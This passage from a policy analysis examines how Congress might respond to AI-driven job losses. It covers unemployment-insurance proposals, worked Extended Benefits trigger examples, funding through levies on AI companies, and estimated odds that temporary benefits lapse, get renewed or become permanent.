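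### Where the sides disagree

Supporters of general reform would not make aid depend on why a worker lost a job. In *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, the Economic Policy Institute argues for strengthening the safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason." This approach helps more people and is simpler to run, but it treats a worker moving between similar jobs the same as one whose occupation is disappearing.

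Arguments for AI-specific aid concern both fairness and the time workers need to change careers. Michael Ryan, a finance commentator whom Blake quotes, said Wyden's proposal recognizes that finding another job and rebuilding a career "are two very different problems." Retraining can take longer than 26 weeks. Supporters of Kelly's bill argue that the industry should pay for the harm it causes. His bill suggests a compromise, because it would tax AI companies but raise benefits for unemployed workers generally, without requiring them to prove that AI caused their job loss.

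Others doubt that unemployment insurance would be enough. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that widespread displacement would require other policies. Unemployment insurance supports people between jobs, so it works less well when there are too few jobs to move to. Proposals for public jobs and dividends rest on this reasoning. The disagreement is over a forecast, since better insurance would be enough if AI mainly moved workers between occupations.

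The first argument against expanding benefits now is that unemployment is 4 percent. Permanently higher benefits would cost employers or taxpayers money every year to protect against displacement that may not happen. Studies of earlier extensions suggest that higher benefits could also slow the return to work somewhat. A 75 percent replacement rate would be far above what most states pay in normal times, and most U.S. studies do not test a permanent change of that size.

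Advocates of acting early reply that waiting also does harm. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence* argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses does not justify waiting, because better programs would help workers today. The failures of state computer systems in 2020 support improving program administration now, but they do not show how generous benefits should be.

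### Public opinion and prospects

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center, nearly 80 percent of Americans said protecting workers in the age of AI was extremely or very important. In an August Gallup survey cited by Roll Call, only 27 percent worried that technology could soon make their own job obsolete, with younger workers the most concerned. Neither question mentioned a tax, a price or a particular bill, so the polls measure concern about the issue but not what people would pay for. The larger child tax credit lapsed even though 57 percent supported it in 2021.

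Other governments have made fewer new proposals, partly because some already have programs that could help displaced workers, such as Spain's RED Mechanism and Germany's short-time work benefit. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, suggested something closer to Sanders's plan in March 2025, when Lee was in opposition. He imagined a Korean company as successful as the chipmaker Nvidia, with the public owning 30 percent, and said people might then rely less on taxes.

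As of early December 2026, none of the American bills had become law. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on January 3 will expire, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Sponsors will then be in a better position, because Democrats will control both houses and Wyden is in line to chair the Finance Committee. But the bills would face the same 60-vote requirement in the Senate and possible veto as the health insurance credits.

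The new majority's aims are also unclear. Roll Call reported that Democrats had not united behind a single plan in September, and neither Kelly nor Sanders had a cosponsor. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Xinhua he expected the party to propose job incentives and to expand education and training. These measures may come before any new cash benefit.

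## What the record predicts for AI displacement

If AI puts many Americans out of work in the next few years, the record suggests that Congress will respond late, with extra weeks of unemployment benefits that have an end date. It will probably renew them while headline unemployment is high and then let them lapse, leaving at most a small permanent change. Some steps in this forecast rest on much better evidence than others:

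| Step | Evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Congress acts about a year after the losses begin | Thirteen months on average before the pandemic, under two months in 2020 | Good, if the losses build slowly |
| It adds weeks of unemployment benefits with an end date | All nine temporary programs | Good |
| It extends or amends them at least once | Eight of the nine | Good |
| It ends them at a headline rate of 5 to 7 percent, even if long-term unemployment is high | All nine, though long-term unemployment was unusually high only in 2013 and 2021 | Fairly good |
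| A smaller permanent benefit remains | Extended Benefits in 1970 and a few trigger options, but nothing from the pandemic unemployment programs | Weak |
| The next emergency payment is larger | A $25 supplement in 2009 and $600 in 2020, with no steady growth before that | Weak |

All nine programs followed a recession. AI could cut jobs while output keeps growing, possibly without a declared recession. Congress has never passed a temporary extension in those conditions, so the forecast is less certain than it appears in the table, and Congress might not act at all.

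### Where AI displacement may differ

Congress could let earlier benefits end partly because most laid-off workers eventually found other jobs. If AI systems keep taking over new tasks, unemployment may stay high, and many people would be left without income each time benefits expired, as happened in Britain between the wars. But lasting job loss does not always produce a high unemployment rate, because people may stop looking for work, retire early or take worse jobs. Trade Adjustment Assistance lapsed in 2022, when unemployment was below 4 percent, although many of the workers it was meant for had never recovered their old earnings.

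Another difference is that AI could raise output while reducing jobs, whereas in a recession output and tax revenue fall together. Larger benefits would then be easier to afford, provided the government taxed the gains. Opponents would also find it harder to claim that benefits cause inflation, as they argued in 2021, because companies would be producing more while displaced workers spent less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an economy in which that lost spending reduces every company's revenue. Opponents could still make the inflation argument if particular prices rose, such as those of electricity or housing.

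People who lose jobs to AI may be better paid than the usual unemployed worker, and well-paid people vote at higher rates. Former lawyers and programmers would also have skills and contacts useful in a campaign. They may not campaign for unemployment insurance, though, because even under Senator Wyden's draft it would replace only about a third of a $125,000 salary. They might prefer wage insurance, tuition or limits on AI.

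Much of the job loss may come from reduced hiring. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a job market in which AI systems compete with 300 people for positions at 25 firms. When an AI worker costs 70 percent of the human wage, about 12 fewer people have jobs, seven because of layoffs and five because of reduced hiring. When AI costs the same as a person, firms lay off nobody, yet about 28 fewer people have jobs. Firms expand less, and AI applicants still win many of the openings because they can apply everywhere at once.

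The simulated market starts with 200 positions for 300 people and holds wages fixed, so its numbers are weak evidence about the real economy. It does show how employment could fall a long way without layoffs. Someone who never got a first job cannot claim regular unemployment benefits and has no former workplace or union to organize through.

Proving that AI caused a particular job loss would be at least as hard as proving that imports did. GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and whether pilot programs could grow fast enough if the losses came quickly. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment claims to follow AI-related job loss in the state. Such a tracker could show which occupations are losing jobs, but it cannot establish whether AI caused an individual worker's job loss, or count people who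 never had a job to lose. Congress will therefore probably pay unemployed workers in general, as it has in every temporary extension of unemployment benefits.

### When Extended Benefits would stop in a state at 9 percent

Extended Benefits would start without a new vote, but the look-back rule would limit how long it lasted.

Suppose a state's unemployment rate is 4 percent through December 2027, jumps to 9 percent in January 2028 and stays there. The state uses the optional trigger based on total unemployment. Its three-month average must be at least 6.5 percent, and at least 110 percent of the average for the same months in either of the previous two years:

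| Three months ending | Average rate | Same months one year earlier | Same months two years earlier | Rate needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2028 | 7.3% | 4% | 4% | 6.5% | Payments start in April |
| March 2029 | 9% | 9% | 4% | 6.5% | Payments continue |
| February 2030 | 9% | 9% | 7.3% | 8.1% | Payments continue |
| March 2030 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9.9% | State fails the test |

The government would normally publish the March 2030 figures in mid-April, and payments continue for three weeks after the week in which a state no longer qualifies. On that schedule, Extended Benefits would stop on Saturday, May 11, 2030, with unemployment still at 9 percent.

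A worker's benefits would then depend on the date of the layoff. Someone laid off in January 2028 could draw 26 weeks of regular benefits and 20 weeks of Extended Benefits. Someone laid off in early September 2029 would get about 10 of the 20 extra weeks before Extended Benefits ended. A worker laid off in mid-November 2029 would use up regular benefits just as the program ended and get no extra weeks.

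In a state with only the mandatory trigger, workers might get no extra weeks. That trigger requires an insured unemployment rate of 5 percent, and this rate counts only people drawing benefits. In an average week of fiscal year 2025, 1.9 million people claimed regular benefits, a little over 1 percent of covered workers. If claims rose in proportion to total unemployment, a state with 9 percent unemployment would have an insured rate of less than 3 percent. Claims rise faster than that in a wave of layoffs, so the insured rate could reach 5 percent for a time, but it would fall again as people ran out of benefits.

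### A state at 6 percent, and both states under the Wyden draft

Suppose unemployment in another state rises from 4 to 6 percent, and all the increase is among office workers, who make up a third of the labor force. Unemployment among office workers would reach 10 percent, about as high as the national peak after the 2008 crisis. But the triggers use the statewide rate, and 6 percent is below the threshold. Workers would get only their regular benefits, however long this went on.

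Wyden's October 2026 draft would be more generous to both states. Its sections on Extended Benefits have the same headings as the 2025 version, and Blake reports an 8.5 percent threshold for the longest benefits, as in 2025. The calculations below therefore assume that the draft keeps the 2025 rules summarized by Senator Bennet.

Under those rules, a state would offer 13 extra weeks when either its own unemployment rate or the national rate averaged 5.5 percent over three months. That would rise to 26 weeks at 6.5 percent, 39 at 7.5 percent and 52 at 8.5 percent. There would be no look-back rule, and people partway through their extra weeks could finish them after their state dropped below the threshold.

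The table uses the earlier example of a worker who made $1,200 a week and would draw $600 a week now or $800 under the draft:

| Worker | Current law | Draft with the 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 9% state, laid off January 2028 | $27,600 over 46 weeks | $62,400 over 78 weeks |
| 9% state, laid off mid-November 2029 | $15,600 over 26 weeks | $62,400 over 78 weeks |
| 6% state | $15,600 over 26 weeks | $31,200 over 39 weeks |
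| New graduate in either state who cannot find a job | Nothing | At least $6,500 over 26 weeks |

The 78-week figures could be too high. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes the draft as doubling benefits to 52 weeks, which could mean 52 weeks in all. In that case the total would be $41,600.

The graduate's payment is the jobseeker's allowance, which the 2025 bill set at $250 a week. The first 26 weeks do not depend on a trigger.

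The 2025 rules would also start extra weeks of benefits in every state if national unemployment rose half a point above its lowest three-month average of the past year. A slow rise would not meet this test. If unemployment climbed from 4 percent by 0.4 points a year, the extra weeks would start only when it reached 5.5 percent, after almost four years.

### Paying for benefits when wages shrink

Employers pay for regular unemployment benefits in advance, through payroll taxes that build up a reserve in good years, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Unemployment Insurance Holding the Line* explains. This works well if the jobs come back and employers refill the reserve. A company that permanently replaces 400 of its 1,000 workers with AI pays the tax on 40 percent fewer people. States charge employers a higher rate after layoffs, but a company that only stops hiring causes no claims and avoids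 the increase.

The rest of the budget has a similar problem. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) puts taxes at about a third of the cost of employing a worker in the rich countries of the OECD. At that rate, if a company replaces a worker who costs $90,000 a year with an AI system that costs $30,000, the government loses about $30,000 in taxes. If the $60,000 saving all becomes profit, the 21 percent federal corporate tax brings in $12,600, leaving the government $17,400 a year worse off before it pays the worker any benefits. It would recover some of this through taxes on shareholders and the AI supplier, and more if the worker found another job.

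In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) model how AI could affect the share of national income that goes to wages. In their model, production requires physical capital and cognitive work, which people or AI can do. The wage share stays stable as long as AI is a tool that people have to operate. Once AI can do every essential task, the wage share shrinks in proportion to (H/S)^ω, where H is human cognitive work, S is all cognitive work including AI's, and ω is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when AI can replace people more easily.

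If ω is 0.5, the labor share halves every time total cognitive work grows fourfold relative to human work. A labor share of 60 percent would fall to 30 percent, then to 15. A growing share of income would go to the owners of chips, robots and other physical capital that AI needs. Growiec and his coauthors conclude that only policies that distribute the income from this capital could reduce inequality for long. They favor a universal income funded by taxes on capital, or giving everyone a stake in the capital itself.

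Wossnig's simulation suggests a different tax base, because the lasting profit in it comes from the fees that AI companies charge for their models. Taxes on robots, computing power or tokens mostly miss that profit. When a country such as Britain imports AI, the fees also go abroad. The United States is home to many of the leading AI companies, so its problem is mostly how to tax wealthy residents. Neither model is a forecast, but payroll taxes would be a poor source of money in both.

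Some proposals would fund benefits from AI sales. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, suggested a 10 percent surcharge on token charges, held in an account for displaced workers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, floated a 3 percent levy on revenue from the use of AI models. Token prices have fallen roughly 200-fold a year, according to a critic Wossnig cites, so a percentage is more practical than a fixed tax per token. A 75 percent benefit floor would cost about $23 billion a year even at current unemployment. Raising that would take about $230 billion in annual taxable sales at Weinberg's rate and almost $770 billion at Amodei's.

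A tax on automation could raise money and slow job losses. In the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, suppose replacing a worker who earns $100 saves a company $70 but reduces spending on the industry's products by $35. If ten companies share the market, the one that automates loses only $3.50 of those sales and its rivals lose the rest, so each company automates more than would be best for all ten. A tax of $31.50 per automated job would correct this, but a universal income would not, because it doesn't change what a company saves by automating.

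Benefits for displaced workers could reduce this problem. The $35 loss follows if workers recover 30 percent of their lost income and would have spent half of the rest in the industry. If benefits raised the recovered share to 65 percent, the loss and the necessary tax would both halve. The basic model also leaves out any spending in the industry by business owners from their profits. This probably exaggerates the damage, but including that spending does not eliminate the problem.

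Borrowing could cover the cost for a while. In Wossnig's simulation, if a government promises a universal income without enough tax revenue, its debt keeps rising because the interest rate is higher than the economy's growth rate. Suppose a country has debt equal to 100 percent of GDP, pays 4 percent interest and runs a deficit of 3 percent of GDP before interest. After ten years, its debt would be about 154 percent of GDP if the economy grew by 2 percent a year, but only about 110 percent if it grew by 6 percent. Faster growth would probably raise interest rates too, so the actual difference would be smaller.

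### Lapse, serial renewal or conversion

Lapse is most likely when the headline unemployment rate has fallen and most of the early recipients have left the program.

A temporary benefit can be renewed repeatedly only if unemployment is high each time it is due to expire and a majority is willing to vote for it again. Governments have usually reduced the benefit's cost as they renewed it, as Britain and South Africa did.

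Making a temporary program permanent requires a law with no end date. In the Senate that means 60 votes or a reconciliation bill, which cannot add to deficits in later years. A permanent benefit passed by reconciliation would therefore need a permanent source of money, which is one reason a tax on AI companies matters.

| Proposal | Most likely path if Congress passes it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One-off checks | Lapse | Each law pays for a single round |
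| Extra weeks of unemployment benefits | Renewal, then lapse | Nine programs followed this path or lapsed without renewal |
| Industry-funded account | Renewal or conversion | A tax can continue after the original benefit ends |
| Jobseeker's allowance | Conversion | The draft has no end date, and the benefit fills a gap |
| Universal dividend | Conversion | Everyone receives it, and a fund can pay it without yearly votes |

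The last two are also the hardest to pass. In a crisis, Congress might instead enact a temporary jobseeker's allowance, as it did for the self-employed in 2020, and that would probably lapse.

An industry-funded account might survive without paying income support. Congress introduced a small surtax on employers to repay the cost of extended benefits, then kept it for decades. Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would set up a national board to support training and education. Money raised for displaced workers could likewise end up paying for courses rather than income support.

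### How likely each path is

The nine American extensions lasted about 2.3 years on average, which implies that each had a little over a 40 percent chance of ending in any given year. Only one ran for more than five years, and none became permanent. Nine cases are too few to rule out a fairly high chance of an extension becoming permanent. Even if that chance were 28 percent, none of the nine would become permanent about one time in twenty.

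If Congress made an AI benefit permanent, its yearly risk of a major change might be closer to the 4 to 5 percent that federal programs in general face. It would then have about a two in three chance of getting through its first decade without one.

Changes of party control would probably make a temporary benefit less secure. The White House changed parties in five of the seven presidential elections from 2000 to 2024. If AI job losses began in early 2027 and Congress took the usual 13 months to act, a one-year benefit would come up for renewal in early 2029, just after a new president took office. Studies have found that agencies and programs are more at risk after a change of party control, but they did not examine temporary cash benefits, so they can't be used to estimate the added risk here.

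These rough odds are for a temporary cash benefit that Congress passes in response to AI displacement, five years after it begins:

| Headline unemployment three years after the law | Lapsed | Still temporary and renewed | Permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 85–95% | 3–10% | 2–5% |
| Above 8% | 30–50% | 30–50% | 10–25% |

The first row follows the American record fairly closely, but the second is mostly judgment. Since the Depression, American unemployment has not stayed above 8 percent for five years, and the foreign programs that lasted through long periods of high unemployment are well known partly because they lasted. The estimates in the second row could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

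### Arguments for a ratchet and for early withdrawal

Britain between the wars is the best argument that AI benefits would become permanent. Parliament kept renewing relief because unemployment stayed high, and Congress could do the same if the jobs lost to AI never return. It would also have draft legislation ready, just as Spain's governing parties already had a coalition agreement, and AI companies would be an obvious source of money. Workers who expected renewals might turn down poor jobs or begin long courses, which would give them more reason to fight for the next renewal.

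However, Congress has twice ended unemployment benefits when long-term unemployment was unusually high, so it does not always protect people who still need help. Large numbers of recipients do not guarantee renewal either, as the end of the enhanced health insurance credits showed. The British payments became permanent only after the government had cut them and applied a household means test. If a ratchet happens, the permanent benefit may be much smaller than the emergency one.

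Others might expect the benefits to end even sooner than the law says. In 2021 governors pulled out of the pandemic programs because employers could not find workers. AI could produce similar complaints if office jobs disappeared while hospitals and builders still had vacancies. Opponents could also point to rising output and a modest unemployment rate. The Trump administration has already proposed a rule that would make claimants do more job searches each week, according to CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits*.

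When states ended benefits early in 2021, job openings were plentiful, yet only about one in eight people who lost benefits found work because of the change. With fewer openings, cutting benefits would probably move even fewer people into jobs, and a displaced accountant can't become a nurse within a few weeks. NELP's *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers* says that each dollar of benefits produces $1.90 of economic growth in a downturn. However, NELP campaigns for higher benefits, and the effect could be smaller if AI were already raising output. Early withdrawal is still a real risk for any program that states run under agreements they can leave, whatever its effect on jobs.

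### Signs to watch

| Sign | Path it favors |
|---|---|
| Headline unemployment falls toward 6 percent while long-term unemployment stays high | Lapse |
| Renewals get shorter and offer fewer weeks, as in 2012 | Lapse |
| Governors leave the program or the federal government tightens work-search rules | Early withdrawal |
| Headline unemployment is still above 7 percent at the second or third end date | Serial renewal |
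| Many states lose Extended Benefits through the look-back rule while unemployment is high | Serial renewal |
| Congress passes a lasting tax on AI companies to pay for benefits | Conversion |
| Republican senators sponsor a jobseeker's allowance with no end date | Conversion |

New unemployment claims will probably give the earliest warning of mass layoffs. They ran at about 211,000 a week in 2026, according to Evermore, compared with a pre-pandemic record of 695,000 in October 1982. But if claims stay low while fewer young people find first jobs, Congress may pass no emergency benefit, because the figures it usually responds to would look normal.

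The new Congress could give some indication in 2027, well before any such crisis. If Wyden becomes chair of the Finance Committee, he can schedule hearings and a committee vote on his bill. The version put to a vote would show whether the jobseeker's allowance still has no end date, and the vote would show whether any Republicans support the bill.
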